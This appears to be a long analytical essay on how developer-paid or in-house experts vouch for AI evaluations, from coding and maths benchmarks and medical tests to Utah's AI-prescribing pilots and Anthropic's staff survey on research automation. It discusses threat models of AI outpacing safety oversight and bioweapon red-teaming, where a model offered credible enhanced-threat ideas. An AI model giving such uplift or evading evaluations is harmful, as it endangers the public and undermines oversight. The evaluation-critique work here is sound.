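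OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole set. If every other problem were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. This selection also made the audit likely to find overly strict tests and to miss tests that let faulty code through. Only the overly strict tests make a developer's models look worse than they are. Even so, 16% is a lot for a set in which three developers had already screened each task. Those earlier reviewers had a harder job because they had to imagine every correct solution that a test might wrongly reject. By 2026, OpenAI could use a capable model's repeated failures to choose which problems to check.

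OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Anthropic nevertheless included both benchmarks in its system card for Claude Opus 5 later in 2026. Experts' approval of a test evidently needs to come with a date and an error rate, because faults that hardly matter when models score 30% can account for most of the remaining failures once they score 80%.

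### FrontierMath and the question of access

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, leaves even less to a grader's judgement because a program can check the answers. It consists of hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

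OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six significant contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part had they known. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted a mistake, saying that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was providing money, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the company.

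Epoch also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 so that it could test models independently. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

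When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and, as Jackson reports, measured a score of about 10%. The December score was therefore a poor guide to the performance of the product people could buy. The April result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have given the earlier version more computing time and used a different selection of problems.

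This could go badly even if the mathematicians were all right about the mathematics. They could vouch that the problems were new and difficult, and the automatic marking was sound. But Epoch hadn't told them what OpenAI could see, so they couldn't vouch that the company had no advantage. A verbal promise was a weak safeguard. The set of withheld solutions was a much better one, because outsiders could rely on it without having to trust OpenAI's conduct.

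### Graders who don't know whose work they are judging

Much professional work has no answer that a program can check. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

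Blinding of this kind mainly protects against favouritism. OpenAI recruited and paid the graders, but a grader who wanted to please the company would not have known which document to prefer. The first results are consistent with this protection. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons, the highest share of any model tested. The share for OpenAI's own GPT-5 was about 39%.

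Blinding fails if graders can recognise the author. Models have habits of phrasing and layout, and a professional who uses one every day may spot them. If OpenAI's olympiad proofs had been mixed with students' scripts, graders would probably have picked them out at once, because readers found the model's prose so odd. Hiding names also doesn't stop graders from rewarding appearance over substance. OpenAI itself noted that Claude did particularly well on the look of its documents, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two human graders agreed only about 71% of the time, so the results depended a good deal on who marked each task.

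Blinding the graders has no effect on OpenAI's choices of occupations, kinds of task, which models to test and when to publish. Most tasks came with complete instructions, whereas a large part of the work in many jobs is finding out what the client wants. A lawyer who fairly prefers the model's brief has judged only that brief, and it would take other evidence to show that the model could do the lawyer's job. Physicians who write marking schemes for medical tests face the same limit.

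### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, software can now replace most of what OpenAI's three medallists did. To use Lean, somebody first writes the theorem in a formal language with exact definitions. The proof, in the same language, must break down into elementary logical steps. A small core program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can rerun the check on their own computer, so it no longer matters who wrote the proof or what they were paid. The main technical precautions are to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and has no placeholder for a missing step.

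Problem 728 in the online catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős is how far a+b can exceed n when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!b! divides n!(a+b−n)!. Here k! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's proof-writing system Aristotle, proved that the excess can fall between any two positive multiples of log n, however close together, for infinitely many n. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, so no panel was needed to look for gaps.

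But Lean could not be used to check whether this was Erdős's question. His published wording was faulty, and mathematicians using the catalogue had only recently reconstructed what he probably meant. They also gave feedback on an initial attempt before the final version settled the problem as they understood it. So Terence Tao, a mathematician who follows such work closely, described the result as a solution in the spirit of the problem, as that community had reconstructed it. People also had to search the literature for earlier proofs.

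Formal statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, subtracting five from three gives zero if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives zero. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of it. As a safeguard, *Magenta* uses an AI judge after Lean has accepted a proof. The judge compares the formal statement and proof with the original problem and the ordinary-language solution, and marks the proof incomplete if something important is missing. The judge can also make mistakes, as NVIDIA's markers did, which may be why the project also asked a former medallist to mark the solutions. A mathematician who only has to confirm the formal statement can concentrate on a few lines and the definitions behind them, however long the proof is.

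## How do clinicians paid by developers vouch for medical evaluations?

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. A program can mark a multiple-choice licensing exam, and for years developers tested medical AI mainly on such exams. But no simple program can judge whether a chatbot should have asked a feverish patient about recent travel before suggesting paracetamol. Developers argue that a medical test without clinicians would be worse than one with clinicians they chose and paid, because engineers would end up deciding what good care looks like. They are right, but that doesn't settle how well the clinicians' approval supports a company's claims.

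### How HealthBench turns physicians' judgement into a score

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, it consists of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. OpenAI selected these physicians. It also chose the raters for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which mentions several steps of onboarding and quality filtering.

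The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. A criterion describes something a good reply would contain, such as advice to call an ambulance, or something it should avoid. Each carries a weight between −10 and 10 points. There are about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation.

OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 marks a reply by checking it against each criterion separately, with no partial credit. The score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn. For example, a conversation about chest pain might have a criterion worth 10 points for sending the person to hospital, another worth 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and a penalty of 8 for suggesting the person take a relative's heart tablets. A reply that sends the person to hospital but also suggests the tablets earns 2 points out of 15, or 13%. If the physician had set the penalty at 10, the same reply would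 have scored zero.

The physicians therefore vouch for the marking scheme but never see most of the replies behind a published score. OpenAI compared the model's marking with theirs on a smaller set of "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had agreed on and which recur across many conversations. The comparison used 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had judged whether a reply met one of these criteria. It did not cover the criteria written for single conversations.

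*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, repeats the check with Google's model Gemma-4-31B as the marker. It measures agreement by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the labels "met" and "not met" equally, even when one is much rarer. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another's. Gemma therefore agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed among themselves, but the physicians often disagreed.

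The choice of marker still made a large difference to the scores. With Gemma as the marker, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 11.6 points higher on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations than the 22.8% OpenAI had reported for the model's lowest reasoning setting. On the consensus criteria, it scored 6.4 points lower. Differences between the answers in the two runs may explain some of the gap. Even so, the *MeditronFO* team decided not to compare its results with published HealthBench scores.

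HealthBench found faults that an exam would probably have missed. According to the survey, the leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their performance fell by a third in the worst case, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. OpenAI published these weaknesses in its own models, which counts in favour of the physicians' work.

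In 2026 OpenAI followed it with HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own criteria written by physicians, and a score that adjusts for the length of the reply. Without that adjustment, a long reply could score higher just by mentioning more things. Other test developers have tried to rely less on judgement. *PhysicianBench* (2026) sets AI systems tasks in a simulated medical record, and a program checks part of the result, such as whether the record ended up in the right state.

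### Ratings of replies to people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October update to ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, all from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated or analysed the model's replies, and others gave general advice.

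The announcement's opening sentence mentions both the 170 experts and a 65–80% reduction in replies that fall short of OpenAI's desired behaviour. The reduction is OpenAI's estimate for real ChatGPT traffic, compared with the August version of GPT-5, though a reader could easily take it for the experts' finding. "Desired behaviour" means behaviour that follows OpenAI's own written guides. The clinicians rated replies to conversations that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty, and they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

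| Subject of the conversation | OpenAI's estimate for real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases, compared with GPT-4o | Replies rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% fewer poor replies | 39% fewer | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 507 |

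The clinicians' figures are decent evidence that the new model behaved better than GPT-4o. They can't confirm the larger numbers, which have a different baseline and come from different conversations. OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, although it recruited them into a network that also helps shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether the raters knew which model wrote each reply, or whether any of them also wrote the ideal replies.

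The raters agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two raters who each labelled a random half of the replies desirable would agree about half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far raters get from chance agreement (0) towards perfect agreement (1). If the two labels are equally common and raters agree 75% of the time, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5.

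Kappa is lower if one label is more common. When both raters call 80% of replies desirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22. OpenAI did not publish the mix of labels in its announcement, so the agreement between its clinicians could be moderate or rather weak.

Even perfect agreement between raters, a kappa of 1, would not show that they were right. Suppose that every clinician on a panel prefers replies that recommend a crisis line in the first sentence, but many people in distress close the chat when they read such a reply. The clinicians would all agree and all be wrong. A company that picks its raters, trains them on one guide and drops those whose ratings stray from it will get more agreement whether or not the guide is good. To find a bias that all the raters share, somebody has to compare their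 ratings with outside evidence, ideally patient outcomes.

### A field study with company authors

Korom and colleagues had some evidence of that kind. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had built AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and a clinician had to acknowledge a red one before going on. For eleven weeks in early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics.

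Penda designed the tool and its rollout. OpenAI funded the study and worked with Penda on the analysis and reporting. Of the 18 authors, ten worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County, so nearly all worked for an organisation with a stake in the tool.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. None of these raters was an author, and the paper calls them independent, but they were in effect contracted experts. They did not know which visits had involved the tool, and nobody had told them about the tool or the study. The clinicians in the clinics did know about the tool, and Penda's managers coached them to act on its red signals.

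In the main part of the study, the raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The published figures imply that, by the raters' standard, about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it contained a treatment error. Either care in these clinics was often poor or the raters were strict, and the number of errors the tool prevents depends on what the raters counted as an error.

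Two physicians rated about a quarter of the visits, and they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error (Fleiss' kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29). This low agreement is less of a problem because the raters couldn't tell which group a visit came from. Random disagreement would therefore tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller, and would be unlikely to create a false one. As with GDPval's graders, blinding also guarded against favouritism towards OpenAI.

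Blinding can't remove a preference that raters share, such as for fuller notes, when the tool changes the thing they prefer. The raters saw notes but never met a patient. AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and its largest effect by far was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors. Some of that reduction may reflect better record-keeping with little effect on care.

Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 may have rated more consistently, since random rating errors shrink the measured difference between groups. But the tool ran on another OpenAI model, and the two models might favour the same kind of note. On history-taking, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other, which fits both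 explanations.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, which gave the study a measure that did not depend on the raters. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't refute the raters, because about 60% of patients gave no answer and most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. The study provides good evidence that the tool improved what physicians saw in the notes, but hardly any yet that patients recovered better.

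### Clinicians hired to call the product

Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that phone patients, for instance to check on them after a hospital stay. It has tested the agents largely by hiring nurses and physicians to play patients. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a test of 306,965 interactions in which clinicians spoke to the agent and flagged safety concerns, the first of three tiers of review. The agent improved over four versions.

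The paper contrasts this with the usual medical benchmarks, which contain hundreds of examples. Larger tests are better for detecting rare faults. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if testers don't see a particular fault in 306,965 calls, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than roughly one in 100,000 similar calls. With 500 clean calls, they could only rule out a rate above about one in 170. Someone also has to play the patient to test an agent before it phones sick people, and it's hard to see who besides the company would pay for that.

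However, the calculation holds only for calls like those in the test, and for faults that the caller would notice. A nurse playing a patient with heart failure knows which symptoms matter and describes them clearly, while a confused 80-year-old may leave out an important one. More calls from nurses would not fix this. The callers also knew whose product they were testing. Their flags are therefore most useful for finding faults, and a low number of flags is much weaker support for the paper's claim that the agent can exceed the typical standard of human clinical communication.

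### Physicians who approve an AI's prescriptions

Utah uses approvals from a company's own physicians to help decide when its AI may act without them. The first pilot went to Doctronic, an online health service whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinician chose the same leading diagnosis 81% of the time and had matching treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study and signed the contract with the state.

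That contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), took effect in October 2025. A year later, a second company, Nolla Health, received permission to let its AI issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages for Nolla and a later change to Doctronic's first phase.

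| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, originally for 250 patients and now for 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Second stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
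| Third stage | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% each month, and every adverse event or clinical disagreement |

Nolla can apply to leave the first stage only after its AI has agreed with the physicians in at least 95% of hundreds of cases and has never missed a rule that should have stopped it. Doctronic needs the state's approval to leave its first phase.

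Doctronic's reviewers appear to be staff, or at best contractors, because the company's agreement refers to its "in-house licensed physicians" and the state says that each company with a renewal pilot employs the physician whose name appears on the prescriptions. The state describes Nolla's two reviewers as "independent" but does not say of whom, so they could be independent of each other and both work for Nolla.

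These physicians also risk less than the signature on a prescription suggests. In the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI, acts only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient. The office nonetheless tells the public that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are unchanged.

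The companies count the disagreements and report them to the office every month. Doctronic's reports must give the agreement rate both for renewals its AI accepted and for those it refused, and Doctronic also promised to share its benchmark results with the state medical board. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

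Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the cases that the first had not approved, which raised the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. This second review could not have lowered the share, because nobody rechecked the first physician's approvals for mistakes.

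The 91% is also hard to interpret without the other 28% of cases. If physicians would have approved nine out of ten requests overall, a program that recommended renewals at random would have scored almost as well. Doctronic has to report the rate of agreement on refusals, which would help to show whether the AI can tell requests that should be approved from those that should be refused. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians noted that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition and that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

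Doctronic's physicians initially declined about one recommendation in eleven, so they were not simply approving everything. Their incentives are mixed, because a physician paid to review renewals may have less work once the AI passes. Their employer has a clearer incentive to reduce physician review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, a price that would be difficult to sustain for long with two physicians approving every prescription.

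The state has begun to rely less on the companies' word. About three months after the launch, the office noted in a status update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic itself had supplied the analyses of cases where its AI and the clinicians disagreed. None of these cases was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had meanwhile found weaknesses that a user could exploit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, lists third-party validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot. Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to give de-identified patient data to state-vetted auditors.

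Outside auditors can count the disagreements again, but they could find out whether the physicians were right to agree only by having their own clinicians review a sample of the approvals. Such clinicians may be scarce. In the same slides, the state asked the medical board for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals.

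## How do staff researchers and red-teamers vouch for safety evaluations?

Anthropic asked 16 of its staff experts whether Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, could replace a junior researcher at the company. It relied mainly on their answers when it declared that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. Outsiders had nothing similar to recheck, whereas Utah's medical board could in principle have its own clinicians recheck the prescriptions that a company's physicians approved.

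### Why Anthropic asked its own staff

Anthropic's safety policy lists capabilities that would oblige the company to strengthen its safeguards. One was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing and limiting risk could not keep up.

Earlier models had been easy to clear, because a model that fails at tasks lasting a few hours can't do a job lasting months. Opus 4.6 no longer failed often enough for this argument to work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February says the model had reached or nearly reached the ceiling on most tasks in one in-house set of machine-learning problems. On a second set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could have ruled the capability out only if the score were below 0.6, a threshold the test's designer had set by judgement. The model solved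 about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, slightly less than the half that counted as a pass.

These scores didn't show that the model could do the job either. The tasks were short and had clear criteria for success, whereas a junior researcher spends weeks on loosely defined projects with other people. Anthropic had no automated test of that kind of work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company's report on the model's tests and safety findings at release, acknowledges that Anthropic ruled the capability out based mainly on qualitative impressions and the staff survey.

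Anthropic's employees are worth asking because they use its models before anyone else does, including models it never releases, and they know what a junior researcher there does. Besides giving a verdict, they reported that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage its own work through an ambiguous week-long task, didn't know enough about the organisation to decide what mattered most, lacked taste, and had trouble revising a plan when new information came in. An outside expert with a week of access would have struggled to learn any of this, and a benchmark score would not have shown it.

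Anthropic had also tried to make less depend on whether the model crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in writing that any misaligned goals the model had did not pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it could comply with its policy without making a close judgment about capabilities. In the February risk report, Anthropic nevertheless made that judgment and used it to support the "very low" rating.

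In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on an employee survey once its formal tests could no longer rule out the capability. He also thought that every other developer's system was worse. Both reactions are reasonable. Surveying staff and publishing a summary gives critics something to examine, and METR could critique the survey only because Anthropic had done this and then shared the questions.

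### The five answers that changed

Anthropic had run a similar survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. That model's *System Card* (2025) describes 18 respondents who were among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool. Half of them thought the model had at least doubled their productivity, but none believed it could fully automate an entry-level role. Heavy users know best how to get good work out of a model, but they may also like it more than most people do. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately added people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

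The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model act over many steps. Eleven of the 16 participants chose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the five who initially answered differently, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

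That was not quite true, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", as the nonprofit evaluator METR found when it reviewed this part of the risk report in May 2026. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be right, but a reply to a different question is not a "no" to this one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR called this a significant problem in its original review but removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

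If the 16 had been a random sample of the staff, their answers would limit how many of their colleagues could have disagreed. If a share p of all staff would have said the model met the threshold, the chance of drawing 16 people who all say otherwise is (1 − p)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 17%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to about one in six employees dissenting. Leaving out the person who never answered raises the limit to about 18%.

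The first round of answers gives a very different result. Five of 16 is 31%, and the corresponding 95% range for the staff as a whole is about 11% to 59%. The choice between the two counts matters far more than the small sample does, and they differ only because of a few private conversations, of which METR saw only summaries.

Neither count measures whether the staff were right. The calculation sets a bound on how many employees held an opinion, and 16 colleagues who use the same tools and talk to each other every day could easily share a mistake.

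### What METR thought of the survey

METR's most damaging objection, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is that the lowest answer on offer, "unlikely", covered any chance under 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result, even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. This would have taken Anthropic no extra effort, and 16 answers under 1% would have been much better evidence.

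The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. Its title named ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards, and its opening described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that tier in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees who knew what their employer hoped to conclude and read that it did not expect these abilities had some reason to lean towards "unlikely". METR considered these flaws minor. It did not object to telling people the survey's purpose, but it suggested neutral wording.

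The follow-up had the same defect as Doctronic's second review of prescriptions, which could only raise the approval rate. Anthropic asked for clarification only from the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, for instance by imagining a stricter threshold than the real one. Rechecking a surprising answer is sensible, and METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But an employee may find it harder to stand by an alarming answer when a colleague messages them about it than to give that answer on a form. Contacting a few of the eleven as well would have shown how often people misread the question in either direction.

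METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. It had some evidence from a randomised trial it published in 2025, in which 16 experienced software developers worked on their own projects with and without the AI tools of early 2025. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. The Anthropic respondents' estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, which also suggests that such estimates are unreliable.

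However, the developers in the trial overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, they would have been too quick to call Opus 4.6 a replacement for a researcher, so their answer that it was not one would be more convincing. METR's stronger objection was to the survey's question about what the model could do after three months of better tools and scaffolding. METR was especially sceptical that people could estimate this upper limit for a model they had not used much, and some of the staff's experience was with versions before the final one.

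METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It graded each of the company's main claims separately on the information provided, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agreed with the claim, so it could accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence that helped, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR wanted outside evidence too. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. The survey's conclusion was probably right, but METR's agreement gives no reason to trust the next survey of the same design.

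### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

One of METR's objections in May became more important later in the year. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research long before then, for example if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Every employee could still truthfully answer "no" to Anthropic's question, because no model could do the whole job of a junior researcher.

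Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) introduced an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in the company's view at the time, Claude wrote a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, and AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report covered events up to 15 July, and that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of it but had not done so.

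METR read the unpublished version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain there than in public. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private numbers, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

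Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was some way short. The staff who made the estimate seem to have been candid about the uncertainty, but the published sentence left out most of it, which better survey questions would not have fixed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

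On the same day, METR published a larger study of Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying data on training, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not test the models itself. Most of its members concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also warns that much of the evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, had several plausible interpretations.

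The estimate is uncertain even on the published evidence. METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's figure and the August report's are both about two, but they don't measure quite the same thing, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace and the August report compared it with the pace of research without AI.

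News reports left out some of these limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to improve on than the open-ended parts of research.

The study also shows how much staff opinion can differ from measured progress. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and that they didn't measure what METR was trying to find out. Both figures could be right. If the work that AI speeds up took 55% of the time needed to improve a model, doing that part 12 times faster would cut the total to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or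 about half the original time. The remaining time might be spent waiting for training runs, for example. A company that used such a poll to measure its overall pace would overstate it several times.

But METR could not have done the study without insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had not lastingly changed. The scores of unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. The interviews helped explain the change. One researcher said that some experiments had never happened because coding up a single idea could take two days, but that staff now tried far more ideas. METR used such testimony alongside other measurements, which is a much better use of staff knowledge than asking 16 people for a verdict.

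Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the organisation's review. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view, based on the study and Anthropic's policy, that the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

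On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes a sufficient speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore accepted that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

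The 16 employees may still have been right about Opus 4.6, since they were judging an older model and were asked only whether it could replace a person in one junior job. But such a judgement may not stay useful for long. Nine months after that survey, Anthropic accepted that it had met a threshold for the pace of research as a whole.

### Experts who test for biological risk

Developers also depend on expert judgement when they assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of this work is red-teaming, which means trying to draw harmful or unwanted behaviour out of a system.

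For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic engaged one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity, whom its system card does not name. Over two days the expert discussed ideas and designs for biological weapons with the model, looked for where its help broke down, and judged how dangerous it was. The expert wrote a detailed report on whether releasing the model would meaningfully help other experts develop new biological threats, and the evaluation had no required score.

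The system card summarizes the report in a few sentences. The expert found that Opus 4.5, unlike earlier models, produced some creative and seemingly credible ideas for enhanced biological threats, and that it made fewer critical errors. Anthropic interpreted these results as a preliminary early warning sign and said they needed further testing. The summary does not give the expert's answer to the question the report was supposed to address. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing findings that made its model look more dangerous, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the expert would have drawn the same conclusion.

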